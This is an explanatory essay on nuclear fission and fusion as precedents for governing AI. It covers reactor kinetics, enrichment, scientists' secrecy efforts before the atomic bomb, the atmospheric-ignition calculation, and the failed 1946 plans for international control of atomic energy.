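# Nuclear fission as a precedent for governing AI, and the argument for mastering it before fusion

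## What are fission and fusion, and why are they compared with AI?

Nuclear fission splits a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium-235, into lighter ones. It powers atomic bombs and every commercial nuclear power station. Nuclear fusion joins light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen. It powers the sun, supplies much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb and may one day run power plants. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. Governments have tried ever since, with partial success, to keep the benefits of the technology while limiting its dangers.

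People who want to govern artificial intelligence (AI) routinely cite that record, especially two agencies and a treaty that came out of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil reactors in the United States.

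### Chain reactions, and why reactors are controllable

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the fission releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, while others escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Whether the reaction continues depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. If k is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, and engineers call the reactor "critical", which is its normal state when running at constant power.

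The speed of growth depends on k and also on how long a neutron lasts before it is lost or causes another fission. With an average lifetime of l seconds, the number of neutrons N after t seconds is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((k − 1) × t / l)

and the power of the reactor rises in proportion. Nio (2025), in *Overview of Nuclear Reactor Physics and Kinetics*, a lecture for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, works through an example with k at 1.001, a tenth of a percent above steady. The lifetime is 0.0001 seconds, so after one second the exponent is 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. A reactor that started at 1 megawatt would stand at 22,000 megawatts one second later, assuming that rising temperature did nothing to slow the reaction. Nobody could run a power station like that.

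Real reactors behave differently because a few of the neutrons arrive late. More than 99 percent are "prompt", meaning they are released at the moment of fission. For uranium-235, the remaining 0.65 percent are "delayed", because they are released only after certain fragments of the split nucleus decay. The fragment bromine-87 lasts 80 seconds on average, and others last well under a second. The mean delay for all delayed neutrons is about 13 seconds.

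This small share accounts for almost all of the average neutron lifetime. Weighting each kind of neutron by its share gives (0.9935 × 0.0001) + (0.0065 × 13), or about 0.085 seconds, roughly 850 times the lifetime of prompt neutrons alone. With that figure in the formula and k still at 1.001, power grows by about 1.2 percent a second. Nio also solves the problem more exactly, by tracking neutrons and delayed emitters in separate equations. In that solution, power first jumps by about 18 percent within a fraction of a second, then climbs at roughly 1.4 percent a second. Prompt neutrons alone would have taken the reactor to 22,000 times its starting power after one second, but with delayed neutrons it reaches only about 1.2 times, an increase that operators and control rods can manage.

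The margin is narrow, though. Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it needs them to keep growing. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth without them, a state called "prompt critical". Two IAEA training pages illustrate the difference. In one, k exceeds 1 by 0.0025, and power rises by about 5 percent in a second. In the other, the excess is 0.012, about five times as large, and the formula gives a factor of more than 10^86. No physical object could sustain that growth for long, so the figure means only that control is lost. Nuclear weapons depend on this fast growth. Reactor designers avoid it, except in a few research reactors whose special fuel lets operators pulse them on purpose.

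Engineers found this margin in the decay of fission fragments and built their control systems around it. This matters when using the reactor as a model for controlling another technology, because reactor control depends heavily on a natural property that may have no equivalent in AI.

### Enrichment

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, according to *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy. Most reactors need a larger share of uranium-235, which enrichment provides. The usual method today is to turn uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Operators link many centrifuges together to reach the share of uranium-235 they want.

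Nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, but developers of newer reactors want up to 19.75 percent. Uranium above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and the figure usually quoted for weapons is about 90 percent. The other bomb material is plutonium, which chemical plants can extract from spent reactor fuel through reprocessing.

Much of nuclear governance relies on the fact that a bomb needs a particular material, and making that material takes industrial facilities. Inspectors can work with the line between civil and military activity, but it is a matter of degree, since a country that enriches uranium for power stations already owns the kind of machine that a weapons programme would need. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws the line too sharply when it describes bomb-grade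 enrichment and reprocessing as steps with no peaceful purpose. The Office of Nuclear Energy lists naval propulsion and some research reactors among the uses of highly enriched uranium, and it mentions government support for reprocessing spent fuel.

### How fusion differs

Most experimental fusion machines aim to join two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into helium. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they are moving extremely fast, which in a power plant requires temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. One fusion does not trigger the next as one fission does, so there is no neutron chain reaction and no k that could rise above 1. If heating, confinement or fuelling fails, the hot gas cools and the reaction stops. *Safety in Fusion*, an IAEA article by Willis and Liou, quotes the agency's physicist Sehila González de Vicente: "if you cannot control the reaction,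 the machine switches itself off."

Fusion plants would still have radiation hazards. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years, and neutrons from the reaction make the surrounding walls radioactive too. González de Vicente expects fusion to produce more low-level waste than fission, but no highly radioactive, long-lived waste.

Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory, got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. But the reaction yielded only 3.15 megajoules, while the lasers drew about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule, cites projections of commercial deployment in the late 2020s and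 early 2030s, but Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told reporters that a commercial reactor is more likely around the middle of the century.

The physics that makes a fusion plant hard to start and easy to stop doesn't protect against a hydrogen bomb. The bomb uses a fission explosion to create the extreme conditions fusion needs, and the reaction only has to last an instant.

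### The terms of the AI debate

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Training and running a model take a vast amount of calculation on specialised chips. "Compute" means both this calculation and the chips that perform it.

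Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The last two terms describe a level of ability, not how a developer would reach it, which makes them harder to write into a rule than a percentage of uranium-235.

### Why people reach for the nuclear case

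Public use of the analogy grew rapidly after OpenAI, an American AI company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. As Klyman and Piliero recount, leading researchers signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an AI counterpart to the NRC.

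Nuclear technology and AI could both cause harm on a similar scale, both have peaceful and military uses, and both emerged amid rivalry between great powers. Klyman and Piliero add that each depends on a physical input that few actors control. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. This is why so many proposals for governing AI start with compute.

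They list at least as many differences. Governments built the bomb and kept control of it, while companies lead in AI. By their count, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. A model that helps a chemist design a drug may also help someone else design a poison, and AI has no equivalent of uranium's enrichment level to distinguish the two uses. Model weights also spread in a way that reactors and warheads cannot, and nobody can recall them once a developer has released them openly.

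Specialists from both fields reached a similar view at a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 people in Washington. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, which scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded in 1945, reports that they found the analogy "informative and incomplete". Participants stressed that people know what a nuclear weapon does, whereas the risks of AI remain uncertain and keep changing. That difference probably matters more for politics than for engineering. Governments had a shared picture of the nuclear danger from Hiroshima before they negotiated, and they have nothing comparable for AI.

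### What researchers have drawn from it

The widest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for articles, preprints and policy reports in English, and reviewed 43 that explicitly use the nuclear domain to draw lessons for AI. She sorted them by the problem each addresses.

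Research comparing AI with nuclear technology covers four problem areas. Some authors study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at international control, because people were then trying to govern something that did not fully exist yet. Others write about security between states, including arms races, deterrence and efforts to keep vital inputs from rivals. A large group asks whether AI needs international institutions or agreements modelled on nuclear ones. An "IAEA for AI" is a popular proposal but also a heavily criticised one, mainly because software is harder to monitor than uranium. The newest work concerns safety regulation within a country and borrows from reactor licensing, accident reporting and liability law. Hatz finds this work fairly optimistic.

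Critics often say that nuclear technology and AI differ too much for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that they misunderstand its purpose. Few writers who use the comparison want to copy a nuclear institution. Many borrow concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted Cold War deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, possibly because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority, and an AI plan that locks in one country's lead could meet the same response. The nuclear case also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. Officials once seriously proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international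 body, so a similar proposal for AI would have a precedent.

On this account, the differences between nuclear fission and AI can also be instructive. If a measure worked for uranium because inspectors could count and weigh it, the same measure would probably fail with software, and it is useful to know that before building an agency around it.

The argument is a good reason not to dismiss the analogy outright, but it proves less than it may seem to. A past failure is a warning for AI only if its cause is present again, so similarity of causes still matters. If the plan of 1946 collapsed because of Stalin and the early Cold War, we can infer little from it about a negotiation over AI between other governments. The third use is even weaker as evidence, because a bold proposal that failed shows that people can discuss such ideas, but not whether they would work. The sample is also skewed, because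 Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI and works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Someone who studied nuclear history and concluded that it had nothing to offer would have been unlikely to meet these criteria.

Hatz acknowledges a deeper limit, which several of the authors also raise. There has been only one nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different treaty or president to see which choices mattered.

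### The mastery argument

Besides these lessons about method, the nuclear case has prompted an argument about timing. According to the mastery argument, people should bring the dangerous technology they already have under control before moving on to a more powerful one. Its premise is that their record with the first is the best available guide to how they would handle the second.

The argument for mastering fission before fusion has no standard text, and its strength depends on what it is applied to. It was first applied to the hydrogen bomb, which American scientists and officials called "the Super" when they argued in 1949 over whether to build it. In that case, the next step was a far more destructive weapon. With fusion power, the next step would remove the runaway chain reaction that makes fission reactors dangerous. With AI, the next step is superintelligence, and the dangerous technology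 already in hand can mean either nuclear technology, which people have had for eighty years and control imperfectly, or the AI models that companies are running now.

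## What did the scientists who foresaw the bomb manage to change?

Before any government negotiated over nuclear weapons, a few physicists tried to manage the danger themselves. They hid results from Germany, helped build a bomb before Germany could, and then argued over whether to drop it on Japan. Much of what they predicted came true, but they changed far less than they hoped.

### The patent and the dispute over publication

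Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He had read an H. G. Wells novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, so he saw the military use early. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936, because a patent could stay secret only if a government office held it. It is unclear whether he meant to hide the idea or to interest the military in it. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, concluded that the patent neither kept the idea hidden nor won the military's interest. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her findings and warns that nobody had independently vetted them.

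Szilard also proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien. The mechanisms he had in mind at the time would indeed not have worked. By December 1938 Szilard had also given up on the idea, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the withdrawal.

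The discovery of fission made the chain reaction an obvious idea. Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all reached it within about a week, according to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion among AI researchers, some of whom call it conservative to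 expect slow progress, while others call it conservative to prepare for fast progress.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might have to stop publishing, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own uranium work without mentioning secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. In March, experiments in New York confirmed that fission releases neutrons. Szilard, Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Edward Teller met and voted on whether to publish. Fermi wanted to, but he was outvoted two to one and accepted the result. The agreement not to publish soon collapsed, because Joliot-Curie's team had just announced the same discovery in the journal *Nature*.

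The French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible, so Szilard's friends tried again. They cabled Paris a plan, which Weart reconstructs. Physicists would submit papers to journals to establish who was first, delay publication, and circulate the manuscripts among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, but the French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they needed discoveries to win funding for nuclear power. They also doubted that the manuscripts would stay out of Germany, or that everyone would keep a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia University group.

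At Columbia, the head of physics also decided to publish, partly because Rabi believed the results had already leaked to Illinois. But the physicist in Illinois had heard them from Szilard and had promised to keep them secret.

The French published their count on 22 April. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a project. Grace holds that the French publication caused several powers to begin weapons programmes. That may be so, but the Columbia group had made a similar estimate, and others could have followed. French silence would probably have delayed the programmes by only months.

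### What the withheld results achieved

Szilard did better when he had only one person to persuade. In spring 1940 Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they cause more fissions, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and relied instead on heavy water, a scarce liquid that came mainly from one plant in Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant. Ord thinks Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to use heavy water. He also reports, however, that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures in an American journal in 1940 and that the Germans seem not to have noticed, which weakens his claim.

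In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft letter to a journal about making a new explosive element, now called plutonium, from ordinary uranium. Szilard saw that chemists could separate it from the uranium, which would avoid the huge cost of enrichment. Turner agreed to delay publication. The team that discovered plutonium in California also withheld the details until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*. German physicists still had the idea by July 1940, and British ones by early 1941. The silence seems to have worked mainly against the Soviet Union, which learned about plutonium from its spies in March 1943.

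Soviet intelligence obtained much else. In July 1941 a British committee finished the MAUD report, which argued that a uranium bomb could be built. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed a summary to Moscow in September, about when American scientists first saw the findings. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, later moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. By October 1945 he had given the Soviets a very detailed description of the plutonium weapon. One Soviet estimate put all the material at 10,000 typed pages, and historians often estimate that it saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

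Secrecy could itself reveal information. Soviet physicists guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when well-known names vanished from the journals. American officials published a report on the project in August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, and cut one sensitive sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers found the missing sentence by comparing the two versions. Szilard's methods worked against a rival who relied on journals, but not against one with agents inside the laboratory.

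### The race with Germany

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated in February 1940 that a bomb would need about a pound or two of uranium-235. Earlier estimates had run to tons. The Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, dozens of times their figure, but an aircraft could still carry it. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon, and that the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. Frisch later explained that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German had therefore very probably had it too.

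This was sensible given what they knew. German chemists had discovered fission, and the German state had supported uranium research since 1939. Germany could probably have afforded a bomb, since by Ord's account it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

In June 1942, however, German leaders decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about mistaken arms races, gives three reasons. The physicists expected to need three or four years, the war effort needed the materials and labour elsewhere, and the leading scientist, Werner Heisenberg, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The third reason is the weakest because it comes from the recollections of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who also remembered Hitler joking about the danger. German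 physicists continued reactor research but never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

These dates weaken the case for racing. The large American effort began in September 1942, three months after Germany had decided against one. By Ord's figures, the United States had spent about $15 million by then and went on to spend about $1.8 billion, so roughly 99 percent of the money was spent after Germany had dropped out of the race. The British and Americans did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until late in the war. Better information could have helped, though Ord points out that it might also have done harm. If the Germans had known in 1942 what the Americans were doing, they would very likely have expanded their programme.

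Albert Einstein regretted signing the August 1939 letter, drafted by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one. He may have blamed himself too much. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but the letter's immediate result was a poorly run committee, whose chairman filed away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. The decisive push came in 1941, when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded to it. MIRI's summary of Grace's work also finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

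*Are you really in a race?* suggests that scientists' advocacy brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. Szilard's letter alone cannot support that claim. Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant's advocacy also counts, so scientists may still have hastened the bomb, but the ten-year figure is a guess.

### Objections from inside the project

By the time the German threat had faded, the scientists had little say over the bomb. When Roosevelt approved a larger programme in October 1941, he limited policy decisions to a small committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the physicists not to discuss policy. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr later persuaded Roosevelt that the Allies should tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but Churchill refused.

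Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He is generally regarded as the only scientist who resigned on moral grounds. Officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them, and the work continued.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilard, sent Washington a memorandum now known as the Franck Report. It argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, in front of observers from other countries. A panel of four senior physicists, among them Fermi and Oppenheimer, considered ways to make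 Japan surrender without killing anyone and reluctantly concluded that none would work.

On 17 July Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the full terms. They also asked him to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw the petition. Ord blames James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, while other accounts say that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until the start of August. The scientists were right about the arms race, but a demonstration might not have prevented it, because the Soviet Union already had a bomb programme and spies supplying it with information.

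*Are you really in a race?* advises experts not to give up their power too easily. The bomb's history supports this, because the physicists had the most influence in 1939 and 1940, when governments needed them to explain that a bomb was possible. By 1945 the US government had the weapon and could ignore them.

### Could the bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer, Teller and others were studying whether a fission explosion could set off fusion. Teller noticed that a bomb would create temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release enough energy to make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, later recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than such a risk. The group checked at once and concluded that the atmosphere could not ignite.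 It had seemed possible only because Teller had used very pessimistic assumptions.

The fullest early version of the argument is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, called Trinity. They compared two rates. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the gain depends on how often they collide and how likely a collision is to end in fusion. It loses energy mainly through electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and give off radiation whenever they swerve past one. Air is largely transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes. The ratio gives a safety factor:

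S = energy lost per second / energy gained per second

A self-sustaining reaction is possible only if S falls below 1.

When the three physicists were unsure of a value, they chose one that would overstate the danger. They assumed that fast nuclei fused whenever they touched, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, more than most real ones would. They still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, S, was in the thousands at lower temperatures and fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. They wrote in the abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

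The margin of 1.6 applies to air already far hotter than any bomb could make it, and it is not a probability. The bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one before passing on their energy. That would take the complete fission of roughly a thousand tonnes of material. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and most of its energy went elsewhere. Expansion would cool the air further, and some of the radiation would draw extra energy from the electrons as it escaped.

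According to a popular story, however, the physicists tested the bomb without knowing whether it would kill everyone. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, repeated the story in a 2026 comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, as a warning that AI developers racing with China would take terrible risks. A long online rebuttal went through the physics and argued, correctly, that the scientists had settled the question before the test. At Trinity, igniting the atmosphere was a joke, and Fermi reportedly took bets on it, although James Conant, a senior official, briefly thought it had happened when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

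Some uncertainty remains about how well they had settled it. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the reasoning before Trinity may have differed from the 1946 version. He knows of a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has not seen it. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when they were extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to show that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a motive to exaggerate the contrast. Even the 1946 report concluded that further work was "highly desirable". Two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory did that work in 1979 and ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans.

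Ord objects to how the scientists reached their answer. A handful of people who wanted the bomb to succeed checked their own reasoning, and secrecy prevented outside review. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which exploded with three times the predicted force. An error that large would wipe out a margin of 1.6, but it would be nowhere near enough to make up a shortfall of a million or more in the energy needed to heat the air. So the conclusion was probably safer than Ord suggests, but outsiders could not have known that. In 1946 the Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk looked "exceedingly weak".

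Ord proposes two remedies that would have been possible without breaking secrecy. One group could have built the best possible case against going ahead, while another repeated the analysis independently. Both would have cost little compared with the project itself.

### What this suggests about AI

Ord and Grace agree that the scientists saw far ahead, but they assess the results differently. According to MIRI's summary, Grace judges Szilard's secrecy by what he could expect it to achieve. She thinks it probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, since that project fell behind for other reasons. Ord gives individuals more credit and thinks several of them may have moved the date of the bomb by a year or more. Yet he finds that the scientists' efforts were "not obviously creating good effects overall". The two studies are not fully independent, because Ord cites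 Grace on Szilard's secrecy and thanks her for comments. Both also start from a case that became famous because the forecasters were right, so we cannot learn from them how often people act on equally confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

Ord uses this history to argue that AI safety research has to proceed alongside the work of making AI more powerful. Some people had suggested that developers leave safety until just before AI reaches general intelligence. Ord replies that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time for safety.

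The bomb supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The MAUD findings reached Moscow in two months, but the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after Trinity, because it had to find uranium and build industrial plants. By analogy, an AI company whose rivals steal its ideas but lack chips may have more time than Ord allows. If the rivals steal the weights of a finished model, the company may have much less time, since they would need only enough chips to run the model.

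Ord's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the leak estimate. Teller raised the ignition question three years before the test, when stopping would still have been easy. He could do so because known physics let scientists make calculations about a device that did not yet exist. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so some of their safety work requires studying real systems. That is a reason to spread the work across the whole of development, as Ord recommends.

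*Are you really in a race?* also warns readers to be careful when people emphasise secrecy. During the war, secrecy shut physicists out of policy, hid the state of the German project from many of those racing against it, and kept the ignition calculation from outside review. It also let mistakes persist. British physicists had made the same error about graphite as the Germans, and corrected it only when the Americans told them.

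Szilard wanted to withhold measurements that would help someone build a bomb, while government officials also restricted discussion of whether to use one. The restriction on discussion caused most of the damage to deliberation, and keeping the measurements secret did not require it, since British scientists gave policy advice inside their own secret programme. Public debate was harder to reconcile with secrecy, because nobody could have publicly debated using the bomb without revealing that it was feasible, a fact Ord counts among the most important secrets.

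## Why did the 1946 plan for international control fail?

The bombing of Hiroshima brought nuclear policy into public debate. Ten months later, in June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, the only ones in the world, if other countries accepted an international authority with power over every dangerous use of nuclear energy. The negotiations had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe study the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). By their figures, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

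### From Bohr's appeals to an American plan

In 1944, Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over international control before an arms race began. His memorandum for Roosevelt called for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security", but it did not cover how to check compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr believed he had won Roosevelt over, but Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that he mostly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, so Churchill was probably not the only obstacle.

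In November 1945 the American official Vannevar Bush proposed that countries first share basic science and then open their facilities to inspection, with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses last. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem, so the Americans needed a proposal to put before it.

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that asked five consultants to draft a plan for international control. Their leader was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The fifth, Robert Oppenheimer, taught the others how a bomb works and drafted much of the plan. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now usually called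 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which set out the most detailed scheme of the period.

### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme worked

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Power stations and bombs draw on the same kinds of plant, so an inspector would have to work out what each owner intended. One estimate was that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they could not look for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. And a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat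 too.

They proposed changing who could own the facilities. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would run all the dangerous activities, including the plants that made bomb material. It would also own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, according to the extract in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Countries could still run power stations and do research with material from the Authority.

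Under this arrangement, an inspector who found a national uranium mine or enrichment plant would not need to know its purpose, because no country could lawfully have one. A country would break the agreement as soon as it started to build an enrichment plant. Under inspection alone, it could legally build the plant, train its staff and run it for years, and would break the agreement only when it diverted the product to a bomb. The consultants wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" that came early enough for other countries to respond.

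The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium, so the Authority could concentrate on very few raw materials. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Under the plan, the Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and each host seized the plants on its soil, no country would be far ahead.

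The plan's weakest technical part was "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs. This was supposed to make it safe to leave power stations under national control. Critics attacked the idea within weeks, and the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press notice, records that General Groves assembled a group of project scientists to assess it. The consultants themselves had conceded that a skilled country could remove the added isotope. Denaturing never worked as they hoped, and without it the Authority would have needed much tighter control over ordinary power reactors.

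### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposal and made several changes to it. He left mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection. This weakened the original design, because a uranium mine not run by the Authority would no longer be a warning sign in itself. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources as a first step.

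Baruch's best-known change was to add punishment for violators. The consultants had relied on early warning and left the response to other countries. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto such action, so he demanded that the veto not apply to atomic violations. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the speech met with warm approval, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

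Baruch's demand that the great powers give up their veto over punishing violations was probably unnecessary. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all made roughly the same objection, that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whether or not the Security Council had voted. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

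Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a rival plan five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, a UN committee would oversee compliance, and the veto would stay.

Neither side moved much over the next six months. At the end of December ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but it seems to have been the Atomic Energy Commission's vote on its report to the Council. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) describes the commission sending that report and the Council returning the problem to the commission in March. The commission admitted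 in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

### Weighing the explanations

The two plans required similar things in opposite orders. The Americans wanted controls first and disarmament last, while the Soviets wanted disarmament first. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. If the agreement then broke down, the Americans would still have their arsenal and would also know where the Soviet sites were. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, secrecy about their progress and secrecy about their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviet order was just as one-sided, because the United States would destroy the weapons it relied on to offset the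 larger Soviet army without good evidence that nobody was building new ones in secret.

Overlapping the steps might have helped, and in December 1945 the State Department drafted a version that allowed it. But when Secretary of State James Byrnes left key passages about stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow, Truman was upset and Byrnes had to put them back.

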